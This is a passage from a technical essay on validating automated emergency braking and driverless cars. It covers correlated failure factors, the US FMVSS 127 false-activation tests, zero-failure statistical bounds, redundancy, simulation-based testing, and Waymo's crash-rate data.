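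It also matters what the accepted rate counts. Spanfelner and colleagues have in mind a rate of safety goal violations, which in this example means all 1,000 needless stops. A manufacturer that counts only the 10 collisions must also estimate how the traffic behind will react, but its measure is closer to the harm that people want to prevent.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts 100 collisions a year from all false assumptions together and allots 20 of them to cans. An estimate of 10 for cans is within that limit. The engineers then do the same for gully covers, worn tyres and every other main source of failure, and add up the results. Spanfelner and colleagues also ask for a rigorous argument that everything left over, such as unlikely combinations of failures, is small enough. That is probably the hardest part, because it concerns things that nobody has measured or perhaps even listed.

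A favourable total does not account for programming mistakes, so engineers who validate the deduction model still have to verify that the software implements it correctly.

### When the factors are correlated

Multiplying the overall averages is correct only if the factors are independent, and here they probably aren't. Suppose cans are more common on motorways, where cars also drive faster and follow each other more closely. The following numbers, again invented, have the same averages as before.

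| | Motorways | Other roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distance driven | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Cans per 1,000 km | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of driving at a critical speed | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Share of driving with a car too close behind | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |

The fleet drives two billion kilometres a year on motorways and encounters six million cans there. With the same values as before for angle and distance, 6,000 of them look like cars at the critical moment. The speed is critical in 40% of these cases, which leads to 2,400 needless stops a year. Collisions follow in 4% of those stops, or 96 a year. The other roads add 100 stops and an average of 0.25 collisions.

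The total is therefore about 96 collisions instead of 10, which is almost five times the can's allowance of 20. Every figure in the "all roads" column is correct, and the error came entirely from multiplying them. If most cans lay in slow city streets, the simple product would have been too high instead.

Correlations of this kind do occur in traffic. Weitzel and colleagues cite earlier research in which the distance that drivers keep varied with the surroundings and the class of road. They conclude that, strictly speaking, engineers may not combine such factors freely. If they suspect a correlation, they should measure how often the combination itself occurs and compare this with the product of the separate probabilities:

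r = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If r is greater than 1, the combination's frequency is higher than the product, and the engineers should treat the combination as a special situation with its own measured frequency. In the can example, the corresponding ratio for a can, a critical speed and a close follower is about 9.6.

This remedy works as long as there are few such combinations. Weitzel and colleagues concede that if every factor is correlated with every other, engineers must measure each combination separately, which is what they were trying to avoid. They regard correlations as exceptions, but say it is still unclear whether their simplifications cause only small errors.

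#### Splitting situations too finely

Too much detail can also make a calculation misleading. Suppose engineers sort the 2,500 needless stops a year by ten kinds of weather, ten levels of light, ten road surfaces and ten types of can. Each of the 10,000 combinations then causes an average of one stop every four years. If the engineers ignore every combination that causes less than one stop a year, they may ignore nearly all the stops.

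Weitzel and colleagues describe an extreme version of this. Under the rating scheme of ISO 26262, a manufacturer could in theory divide all driving into endlessly many events, each so rare that it needs only the lowest level of protection. Spanfelner and colleagues allow engineers to neglect combinations that occur rarely enough. This is safe only if they add up everything they neglect and check that the sum is small.

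To decide how much detail is worthwhile, Weitzel and colleagues weight each condition by how much it worsens the outcome and multiply this weight by how often the condition occurs. They subdivide a condition further only if its product is large enough relative to the largest product, with a threshold of one tenth in their example.

They also allow for a "rest" that covers conditions nobody has thought of. Suppose roads are dry for 85% of driving, it rains lightly for 10% and heavily for 4%, and the last 1% is the rest. If a needless stop leads to a collision in 1%, 2% and 10% of cases under the known conditions, and the engineers pessimistically guess 50% for the rest, the average is

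0.85 × 1% + 0.10 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.95%.

About a quarter of this figure comes from the guess. Readers can see from the calculation how much the figure depends on the unknown conditions, but the method doesn't provide any more information about them.

The frequencies also vary between countries. Weitzel and colleagues note that a sample of driving situations for the whole of Europe would have to include heavy snow and great heat, which occur mainly in particular countries. The European average could meet the accepted rate even if the danger were concentrated in a few countries, and they doubt that the public would accept this.

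### Test suites built from adverse factors

Separate estimates are practical for an assumption that fails for one simple reason. Object recognition fails for many reasons at once, so Spanfelner and colleagues propose a test suite that combines them. Their example is a video system in which a false detection can violate the safety goal. The engineers first identify the factors that make recognition with this sensor harder, which might include low sun, rain, dirt on the lens and shadows on the road.

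The suite then combines the factors according to a *design of experiments*, a plan for getting as much information as possible from a limited number of trials. Four factors at three levels each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of levels at least once. Such a plan can reveal that low sun and a wet road are worse together than separately, but it may miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a dirty lens are all present.

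Running the suite gives a rate of false detections, but engineers can't simply carry that rate over to the road, because the suite contains far more bad conditions than ordinary driving does. Suppose the sensor reports one false object per hour in low sun on a wet road, which accounts for 2% of driving, and one per 1,000 hours otherwise. The rate on the road is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021 per hour.

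A test suite that spends half its time in the bad condition would produce about 0.5 per hour, roughly 24 times too many. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore want test durations to reflect how often the factors occur. Engineers could also test the bad conditions for longer and then weight the results.

The engineers next estimate how often a false detection leads to a violation of the safety goal. They describe the remaining stages of signal processing statistically or simulate them. This gives a rate for the whole system with a stated level of confidence, which they compare with the accepted rate.

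Spanfelner and colleagues think an outside assessor could evaluate a company's process for testing its sensors and algorithms, but they consider it neither possible nor reasonable for an assessor to evaluate an algorithm in general. A standard test suite would simplify approval, but it would have to be specific to one type of sensor. In 2012 they thought it was too early for such a suite, because the technology was new and companies regarded essential parts of it as their own intellectual property.

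#### Real data instead of idealised data

Spanfelner and colleagues insist that engineers test each stage with the actual output of the stages before it, whichever model they are validating, because no stage receives perfect data in use.

For example, the algorithm that recognises cars might classify an object as a car if it is at least 1.4 metres wide. A motor tricycle is 1.2 metres wide, so with exact data the algorithm never confuses the two. If the width measured from the video has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the tricycle appears wide enough to be a car in about 2% of measurements.

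Besides introducing measurement error, the earlier stages rely on assumptions that can be false. If the object detection merges two cyclists riding side by side into one wide object, the classifier will classify them as a car even if the width measurement is precise. An engineer who tests the classifier with a hand-made list of correctly separated objects will never see this misclassification.

The rule limits how far anyone can validate an assumption "on its own". For example, the assumption that an object of a certain width is a car refers to the width that this sensor and this software report. If a supplier replaces the camera or updates the object detection, earlier results may no longer apply, even if vehicles have not changed.

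### The false-activation tests in the US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking, contains two tests, each aimed at a particular wrong interpretation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, adopted the rule in May 2024. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

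The first test resembles the gully cover example. Testers lay a steel plate of the kind road workers use to cover trenches flat on the track and fix it in place. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. The car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight and drives over it. In the second test, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. A system that misjudges their position, or its own path, might brake for them.

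Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking. In the runs with braking, they press the pedal when the car is 1.1 seconds from the plate or the gap, about 24 metres away. The system fails if it makes the car's peak deceleration at least 0.25 g greater than the driver's braking alone would produce, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A system can therefore pass even if it brakes needlessly at just under 0.25 g for one second, which takes almost 9 km/h off the car's speed.

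These are black-box tests of a whole car, but they still provide evidence about an assumption because the plate creates the condition that would break it. A system that mistakes any large metal object for a vehicle is likely to fail the tests.

However, a few passes reveal little about rare failures. A car that brakes for the plate in one approach out of 20 has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. The standard sets a limit on braking but no accepted error rate. The tests also don't measure how often cars encounter such plates, so a pass or a failure alone isn't enough to do the calculation used for the can.

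The track conditions are also unusually clean. The surface must be dry and free of debris, which would rule out a drink can. The standard allows no rain or fog, no bridge or sign overhead, and no other object within 7.4 metres of the car's path unless the test calls for it. Truckers have reported needless braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guard rails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* (2026). The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but its track conditions exclude both triggers. All cars take the same two tests whatever their sensors, although Spanfelner and colleagues consider it necessary to match tests to sensors. A flat steel plate is an obvious challenge for a radar, but a shadow might be harder for a camera.

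The trade publication Automotive Fleet reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, argues that systems built to the standard would cause more rear-end collisions. This is the same hazard as in the radar-brake example. Two tests with fixed objects can't show whether the Alliance is right, because that depends on how often needless stops occur in traffic and how closely other cars follow.

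The standard is in force, but carmakers don't have to comply yet, and most have until 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the extension as decided, but it describes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The proposal would also clarify the permitted tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking that a system can detect its own malfunctions.

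The carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

### Assumptions about other road users

Drivers vary in their behaviour, unlike a steel plate. The radar brake can brake early enough only if its designers assume a limited range of driver behaviour, so validation has to establish how often real drivers fall outside that range.

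Small differences in these assumptions matter. Standard No. 127 includes tests in which a dummy car brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g while the test car follows 12 to 40 metres behind. These figures set the test conditions and do not measure how hard drivers brake. Suppose a designer nevertheless took 0.5 g as the hardest braking to expect. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop. At 9 metres per second squared, the hard braking used in the earlier example, it needs only about 27. The car ahead would stop in 23 metres less than the system predicted, more than half the longest following distance in the test.

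The standard also makes an assumption about how the driver of the test car reacts. In tests with a stationary car ahead, the system must prevent a collision without the driver's help at speeds of up to 80 km/h. Between 80 and 100 km/h, the testers always brake as well, about one second after the collision warning and hard enough to slow the car at an average of 0.4 g. A pass at 100 km/h therefore shows that the car can stop in time with a driver who reacts in this way. It does not show the same for a driver who ignores the warning, or for one who takes two seconds to brake and so travels up to 28 metres further before pressing the pedal.

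Engineers can compare such values with recordings of real drivers. If 2% of drivers in comparable situations take longer than the assumed time, that 2% enters the calculation in the same way as the share of cans that reflect like cars. Comparable data are hard to get, however. Ordinary traffic contains very little emergency braking, so even a large recording may show mainly how drivers slow down for traffic lights. Volunteers in an experiment may be more alert than tired commuters. Following distances also vary with the surroundings and the class of road, so figures from a motorway may not hold in a city.

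## How is the implemented system validated as a whole?

Engineers can also run the finished system in realistic situations and count how often it acts wrongly. This is a black-box test of the technical system model. It can expose programming mistakes as well as false assumptions, and the engineers don't need to know which of the two caused a needless stop. In the notation introduced earlier, they estimate

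p = P(g(w) ≠ h(w)),

where w is a situation picked at random from those the system will meet in use. If the system acts wrongly in k of n such situations, the estimate is k/n.

Somebody has to work out h(w) for each situation from evidence other than the system's own classification. This is easy for a can on an empty road, but deciding whether a driver could still have swerved in time may require reconstructing the situation.

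Driving is hard to divide into separate situations, so engineers usually count failures per hour or per mile. These rates work better for needless stops, which can happen at almost any time, than for missed stops, which can happen only when a collision is unavoidable.

### The zero-failure bound

A good system may complete a long test without any failure. Its failure rate is then probably low but not necessarily zero. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving n hours without one is

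e^(−λn).

The engineers look for the rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

The value 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability would also depend on what the engineers knew beforehand.

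If people accept one needless emergency stop in 10 million hours, engineers need 30 million hours of driving without one, which would take 1,000 cars about 3.4 years of driving day and night. If one needless stop occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. A system that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing the 30 million hours without a needless stop, and even a system ten times better has only a 74% chance.

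For missed stops, the same formula applies to the number of emergencies. If a car faces an unavoidable collision once in 100,000 hours, the 30 million hours contain about 300 such emergencies. Even if the brake fires in all of them, the engineers can conclude only that it misses fewer than about one in 100.

### The mileage calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to fully autonomous cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

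That is a lower limit, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, testers must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, this takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles if the difference is small.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
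|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figures in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If testers accept a 50% chance, about 5 billion miles are enough to detect the improvement in the death rate. The required distance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a 5% improvement instead of a 20% one would take 215 billion miles.

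Kalra and Paddock consider even these numbers optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many injuries go unreported, and the benchmark changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers cannot prove their cars are safe by test driving alone before releasing them, and that some uncertainty will remain even with other methods.

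### Very low failure rates

Aviation faced this problem earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

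Extrapolating from the failures that engineers repair during the test may not shorten it to a practical length. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

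Testing faster than real time helps if the system is slow. If a system receives one input per day and a test bench can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system processes about ten inputs per second or more, so its testing can't be sped up much. Testers also have to determine the right answer to each input.

### Redundant parts

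Designers often try to reach a low failure rate by combining several less reliable parts. In Butler and Finelli's example, separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. Each version fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one execution per second, the system's probability of failing within an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

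No feasible experiment can confirm independence between versions at the very low failure rates for which designers need it. Suppose independence predicts one joint failure in several billion hours, but the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. As Butler and Finelli point out, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. An experiment can refute independence when joint failures are frequent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did so by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and finding far more joint failures than independence predicts.

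The same problem arises if the emergency brake requires both a radar and a camera to report a vehicle. Suppose each sensor reports a vehicle wrongly in 1 in 10,000 situations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 in 100 million situations. But if the camera is also wrong in 1% of the situations where the radar is wrong, both are wrong in 1 in a million, a hundred times as often. To demonstrate the rate of 1 in 100 million by testing, engineers would need 300 million situations without a joint error, as many as they would need to demonstrate the same rate for a system with a single sensor.

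A shared deduction model can cause joint failures. A dummy car may fool both the camera and the radar, because designers may assume for both that anything resembling a car is a car. Butler and Finelli's three teams all work from the same specification. If it treats every vehicle-type reflection as a vehicle, all three versions will brake for the can, even if the teams work separately.

### Simulation

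Simulation can cover many more hours of driving than road testing. 10,000 computers simulating driving at normal speed complete 30 million hours in 125 days. Engineers can reduce the number of hours needed by choosing which situations to simulate. But the result applies to real roads only if the simulator represents them well, including how often each kind of situation occurs.

#### Scenario-based testing

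In scenario-based testing, engineers select or generate traffic situations and run the system in each. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) presents a method that automates the selection. The method starts from a formal model of the environment, which contains the engineers' assumptions about factors such as lanes, weather and the behaviour of other vehicles.

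A coverage criterion determines which combinations of manoeuvres by the surrounding vehicles the tests should include. For each combination, the engineers' software uses a model checker, a program that searches the possible runs of a formal model, to try to prove that the combination cannot occur. If the combination can occur, the model checker returns a counterexample, which serves as an outline of the scenario. The software then fills in the details by sampling, for example by replacing "dusk" with an exact time between 16:00 and 22:00. Finally, the driving simulator CARLA runs the scenario with the AI driver in control.

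A monitor checks whether the AI driver met the requirement, such as avoiding a collision, and whether the planned scenario took place. If the scenario did not take place as planned, the environment model may be too crude. However, Goyal and colleagues treat the simulator as the ground truth, so the monitor compares one model with another and cannot detect an error that both contain.

As with the test suites built from adverse factors, the share of failed scenarios is not the failure rate on the road. The distributions used for the scenario details also rest on assumptions, because they come from experts or earlier data.

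#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* deliberately simulates dangerous situations too often and then corrects for this. Each failure counts with the weight

P(w) / Q(w),

where P(w) is the probability of the situation on the road and Q(w) its probability in the simulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a can lies ahead in one of every 10,000 situations, that the brake fires needlessly in 2% of those cases, and that it makes no other errors. The failure probability is then 2 in a million, so engineers using ordinary random sampling would need about 50 million runs to see 100 failures.

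Now suppose they put a can in half of the simulated situations. In 10,000 runs they meet about 5,000 cans and see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 in a million.

The engineers get about the same precision with 5,000 times fewer runs. But P(w) comes from outside the simulation, so if cans are really ten times as common as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs will not correct it. The method also cannot assign a weight to failures in kinds of situations that the simulation never generates, such as those with gully covers if nobody programmed any.

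#### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way the system can fail. At each step of a simulation, a search algorithm, often one that learns by trial and error, chooses disturbances such as errors in the radar signal or sudden braking by the car ahead. The algorithm is rewarded for bringing the system closer to a failure and penalised for each unlikely disturbance, so it favours failures that don't require very unlikely events.

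For example, one route to a collision might require a brief radar dropout, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and hard braking ahead, with a probability of 1 in 100. If these events are independent, the route has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The algorithm would select this route over one that requires five separate sensor errors with a joint probability of 1 in a billion.

The search shows engineers what to repair, but it does not give them a failure rate, because it concentrates on the worst cases and may miss some routes. It also ranks the routes by probabilities that someone had to supply. If radar dropouts and hard braking tend to coincide, for instance in heavy spray, the first route is much more likely than those probabilities indicate.

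All three methods therefore reintroduce assumptions about the world into a test that was supposed to be independent of them. The simulator requires a description of what exists on the road, how often it occurs and how the sensors respond. Its programmers may have taken that description from the system's own deduction model.

### Data from a driverless fleet

A fleet in service can be assessed from its driving on real roads, without simulation. The largest published record is from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, on surface streets in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

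Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. It calculates the human crash rates from police reports and mileage statistics, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

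| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars in charts. The intervals in the table are recalculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 3, 80 and 183). They treat the human rates as exact, so they leave out the uncertainty about unreported crashes. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the main finding does not depend on that correction. But Waymo went too far in a September 2026 post when it claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, because 841 is the estimated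 difference from the human benchmark, not a minimum.

The zero-failure bound shows that a clean record over a short distance is weak evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. The upper limit on their crash rate is 3/8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, they also had none in 67 million miles, so the upper limit there is about 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

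Waymo could show a difference with far fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock calculated because injuries are much more common than deaths and the reduction is much larger than 20%. Waymo's total mileage is close to their figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a fleet with no fatal crashes, while Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Their benchmark also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

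Other studies have found similar results. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, analysed about 50 million driverless miles. Companies also record minor contacts that human drivers would not report, so the researchers first judged which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 95% interval for this reduction is about 60 to 76%, allowing only for chance variation in the 64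 crashes.

#### Needless stops in the fleet data

Crash data do not measure how often g(w) differs from h(w). If a robotaxi brakes for a can on an empty road and nobody hits it, the crash count stays the same. The data do bear on the hazard in the radar-brake example, where a car stops needlessly and the car behind runs into it. IIHS found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

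In Waymo's own data, there were 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind, 48% fewer than the expected 169. Intersection crashes were 96% fewer than expected. Needless braking could be one reason for the smaller reduction in rear-end crashes. Another could be that a car waiting at a traffic light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, and the two effects cannot be separated using these totals.

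### New cities and new software

The data strongly support the conclusion that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than the human average in these five areas and on these streets. Applying that result elsewhere assumes that nothing relevant to safety has changed.

For example, Waymo noted in an earlier edition of its safety page that the cities where it then operated have no significant snowfall, so neither its robotaxi data nor the data on human drivers include snow. In July 2026 the company announced that it would soon start driving without a human behind the wheel in Denver, where snow is common. It also plans services in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. Driving in Phoenix does not test how the cars handle snow or left-hand traffic, however many miles they complete there.

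Changes to the system raise the same question. The results from the 271.3 million miles are averaged over years of software updates, and Waymo has begun testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Butler and Finelli treat each repaired program as a new one, so testers must establish its reliability again or predict it from a model. On a strict reading, every update would reset the mileage count to zero. Engineers can argue that an update leaves most of the behaviour unchanged, but that argument depends on knowledge of the system's internals, which black-box evidence does not provide.

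A large fleet collects new evidence quickly. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At the human rate, roughly 190 injury crashes would have occurred over that distance, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would become apparent within months. But the company would learn this from cars that were already carrying passengers. It would also learn very little about deaths, since fewer than one would be expected over that distance at Kalra and Paddock's national rate.

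### The representativeness problem

Every statistical argument from a sample requires the sample to reflect the whole in all respects that matter. Poddey and colleagues argue that this is especially hard to achieve for a complex system in an open environment, and call this difficulty the *representativeness challenge*. The surroundings have infinitely many features, so no sample can match them all. Engineers have to decide which features matter based on the system's purpose and sensors.

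To plan a representative black-box test, engineers must know what the system responds to and what might mislead it, even though such a test is supposed to require no knowledge of the system's internals. This is much of what they would examine to validate the deduction model.

The consequences can be large. Suppose a test fleet drives 30 million hours on clear roads, where the system fails once in 100 million hours. The fleet has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and the engineers would then report a rate below one in 10 million. If customers spend 1% of their driving time in snow, where the system fails once in 10,000 hours, the overall rate is

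0.99 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in a million hours,

or ten times the reported limit. The formula 3/n contains no term for this error, and another 30 million hours on clear roads would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

A fleet in service partly avoids the problem, because its journeys are the actual use of the system and nobody has to select a sample or know which features of the road matter. But somebody must still decide what to match when comparing the fleet with human drivers. Waymo matches location. Its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it does not match time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.

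The problem also arises when anyone uses the record of past journeys to predict future ones. Poddey and colleagues stress that an open environment keeps changing, and new features and interactions can appear after the system goes on sale. Even a complete record of past journeys would not include a new kind of vehicle, such as a low cargo scooter with an unusual radar reflection.

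## Do the two kinds of validation give the same answer?

In one kind of validation, called the *assumption route* here, engineers validate the deduction model and verify that the software implements it correctly. In the other, the *system test*, they run the implemented system and count its failures. Spanfelner and colleagues write that both "lead to the same result" and differ only in how engineers get there. Their proposed extension of ISO 26262 therefore requires evidence about either the deduction model or the implemented system, but not both.

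Shortly before this, they write that engineers need to consider the validity of the environment model "on its own". This probably means "separately from the implementation", because the remark follows an argument that a correct implementation doesn't make the assumptions true. On that reading, the remark doesn't make the assumption route compulsory for engineers who test the system.

They state the equivalence without deriving it. Whether it holds depends on what engineers measure and on what they want to know.

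### From broken assumptions to failures

In the notation introduced earlier, a system that acts correctly whenever all assumptions hold can fail, with g(w) ≠ h(w), only outside A, so

P(g(w) ≠ h(w)) ≤ P(w is not in A).

The frequency of broken assumptions is therefore an upper limit on the frequency of failures. The exact relation has one more factor:

P(g(w) ≠ h(w)) = P(w is not in A) × P(g(w) ≠ h(w) | w is not in A).

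The last factor is the share of broken assumptions that lead to a wrong action. The upper limit is exact only if this share is 1. It can be lower, as with the brake that stops for a gully cover just as a real collision becomes unavoidable.

Software faults add a second term to the limit. This term is the probability that the system acts wrongly inside A, and verification has to keep it small. A system test counts both kinds of failure together, so Spanfelner and colleagues think engineers might not need verification if they can show that the test is statistically significant.

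In the ideal case, with unlimited data from the same roads, a complete list of assumptions and faultless software, both approaches give the same failure rate, provided that engineers on the assumption route also measure the share of breaks that cause a wrong action. That share depends on g. Engineers can't learn how many cans make the car brake by studying cans alone, because the radar and the software also affect the result. The assumption route therefore includes a small system test, unless engineers settle for the upper limit.

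### A worked case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assumption breaks once in 1,000 hours of driving and that one break in 50 causes false braking. The rate of false braking is then

1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000,

or 2 in 100,000 hours. The upper limit from the breaks alone is 100 in 100,000 hours, which is 50 times too high.

The two kinds of validation can therefore give opposite verdicts. If people accept one false braking in 10,000 hours, the system is good enough, and a long system test would show this. But an engineer who knew only how often the assumption breaks could not approve the system. Rejecting it would be a safe mistake, but the manufacturer might then redesign an adequate brake.

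The two kinds of validation also require different amounts of driving. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 events, as in the mileage calculation. Engineers would see 96 breaks in 96,000 hours of driving but would need 4.8 million hours to see 96 cases of false braking. To calculate the failure rate from the breaks, they must also estimate the share of breaks that lead to false braking, which is one in 50 here. They can do this by staging breaks on a test track. Because the errors of the two estimates combine, they need about twice as many events of each kind for the same precision. That requires roughly 192,000 hours on the road, a twenty-fifth of the 4.8 million, and 9,400 staged breaks.

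Now suppose the manufacturer introduces the car in a new city where the assumption breaks 20 times as often.

| | First city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 50 hours |
| Share of breaks that cause false braking | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| False braking | 2 in 100,000 hours | 40 in 100,000 hours |
| Driving needed for 96 breaks | 96,000 hours | 4,800 hours |
| Driving needed for 96 cases of false braking | 4.8 million hours | 240,000 hours |

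Engineers who rely on the system test from the first city would predict 2 cases in 100,000 hours and approve the car. The true rate in the new city is 40 in 100,000 hours, four times what people accept. Engineers who validate the assumption instead would count how often it is broken during 4,800 hours in the new city, multiply by the known share of breaks that lead to a case, and predict 40 cases in 100,000 hours.

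A new system test of 4,800 hours would give some warning, since it would produce about two cases of false braking on average, compared with 0.1 at the old rate. But it has a 15% chance of producing none, and two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The prediction of 40 is correct only because the share stayed at one in 50. If the new city's litter reflected radar more strongly, more of the breaks would cause braking, and the engineers would have to repeat the track tests with the local litter.

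### How many perception errors matter

Recorded traffic gives an idea of how far the upper limit can exceed the real risk. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three object detectors on two public collections of recorded drives and compared the results with human annotations. They calculated how much speed a car would lose by braking for each phantom object, and the hardest braking needed to avoid each missed object. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

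One detector, which combined laser and camera data, missed 3,865 cars for some time in the first collection. In 919 of these cases, avoiding the car would have required braking at 4 metres per second squared or more. This count overstates the danger because the calculation ignores lanes and so includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. About 90% of the critical missed cars in that collection were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify safety.

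Their data also include a phantom object that a detector reported 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking in response would have been mild at every moment, but it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. A count of wrong detections per image doesn't show how long an error lasts.

No car acted on the detectors' output in this comparison. In real driving, a planner may correct its path when the detector picks up the missed object again, so some of the errors that Kaul and colleagues rate as critical might have had no consequences.

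### Failures that only the whole system reveals

The upper limit is valid only if the list of assumptions is complete. Engineers cannot measure an assumption they have not listed, and the system can fail because of it even when every listed assumption holds. Suppose cans cause 2 needless stops in 100,000 hours and gully covers cause another 3, but nobody knows that gully covers reflect radar. The assumption route gives a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours, or 20 in a million. A system test of a million hours would count about 50, because it includes stops from causes nobody has thought of.

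Errors can also combine. Suppose a car's radar places the vehicle ahead two metres further away than it is, and the brakes respond a tenth of a second later than the designers assumed. At 72 km/h, the car travels another two metres during that delay. If the design leaves a margin of three metres, either error alone is harmless, but together they make the car stop four metres further on than planned and hit the vehicle ahead. Engineers who checked each assumption separately against the margin would have accepted both.

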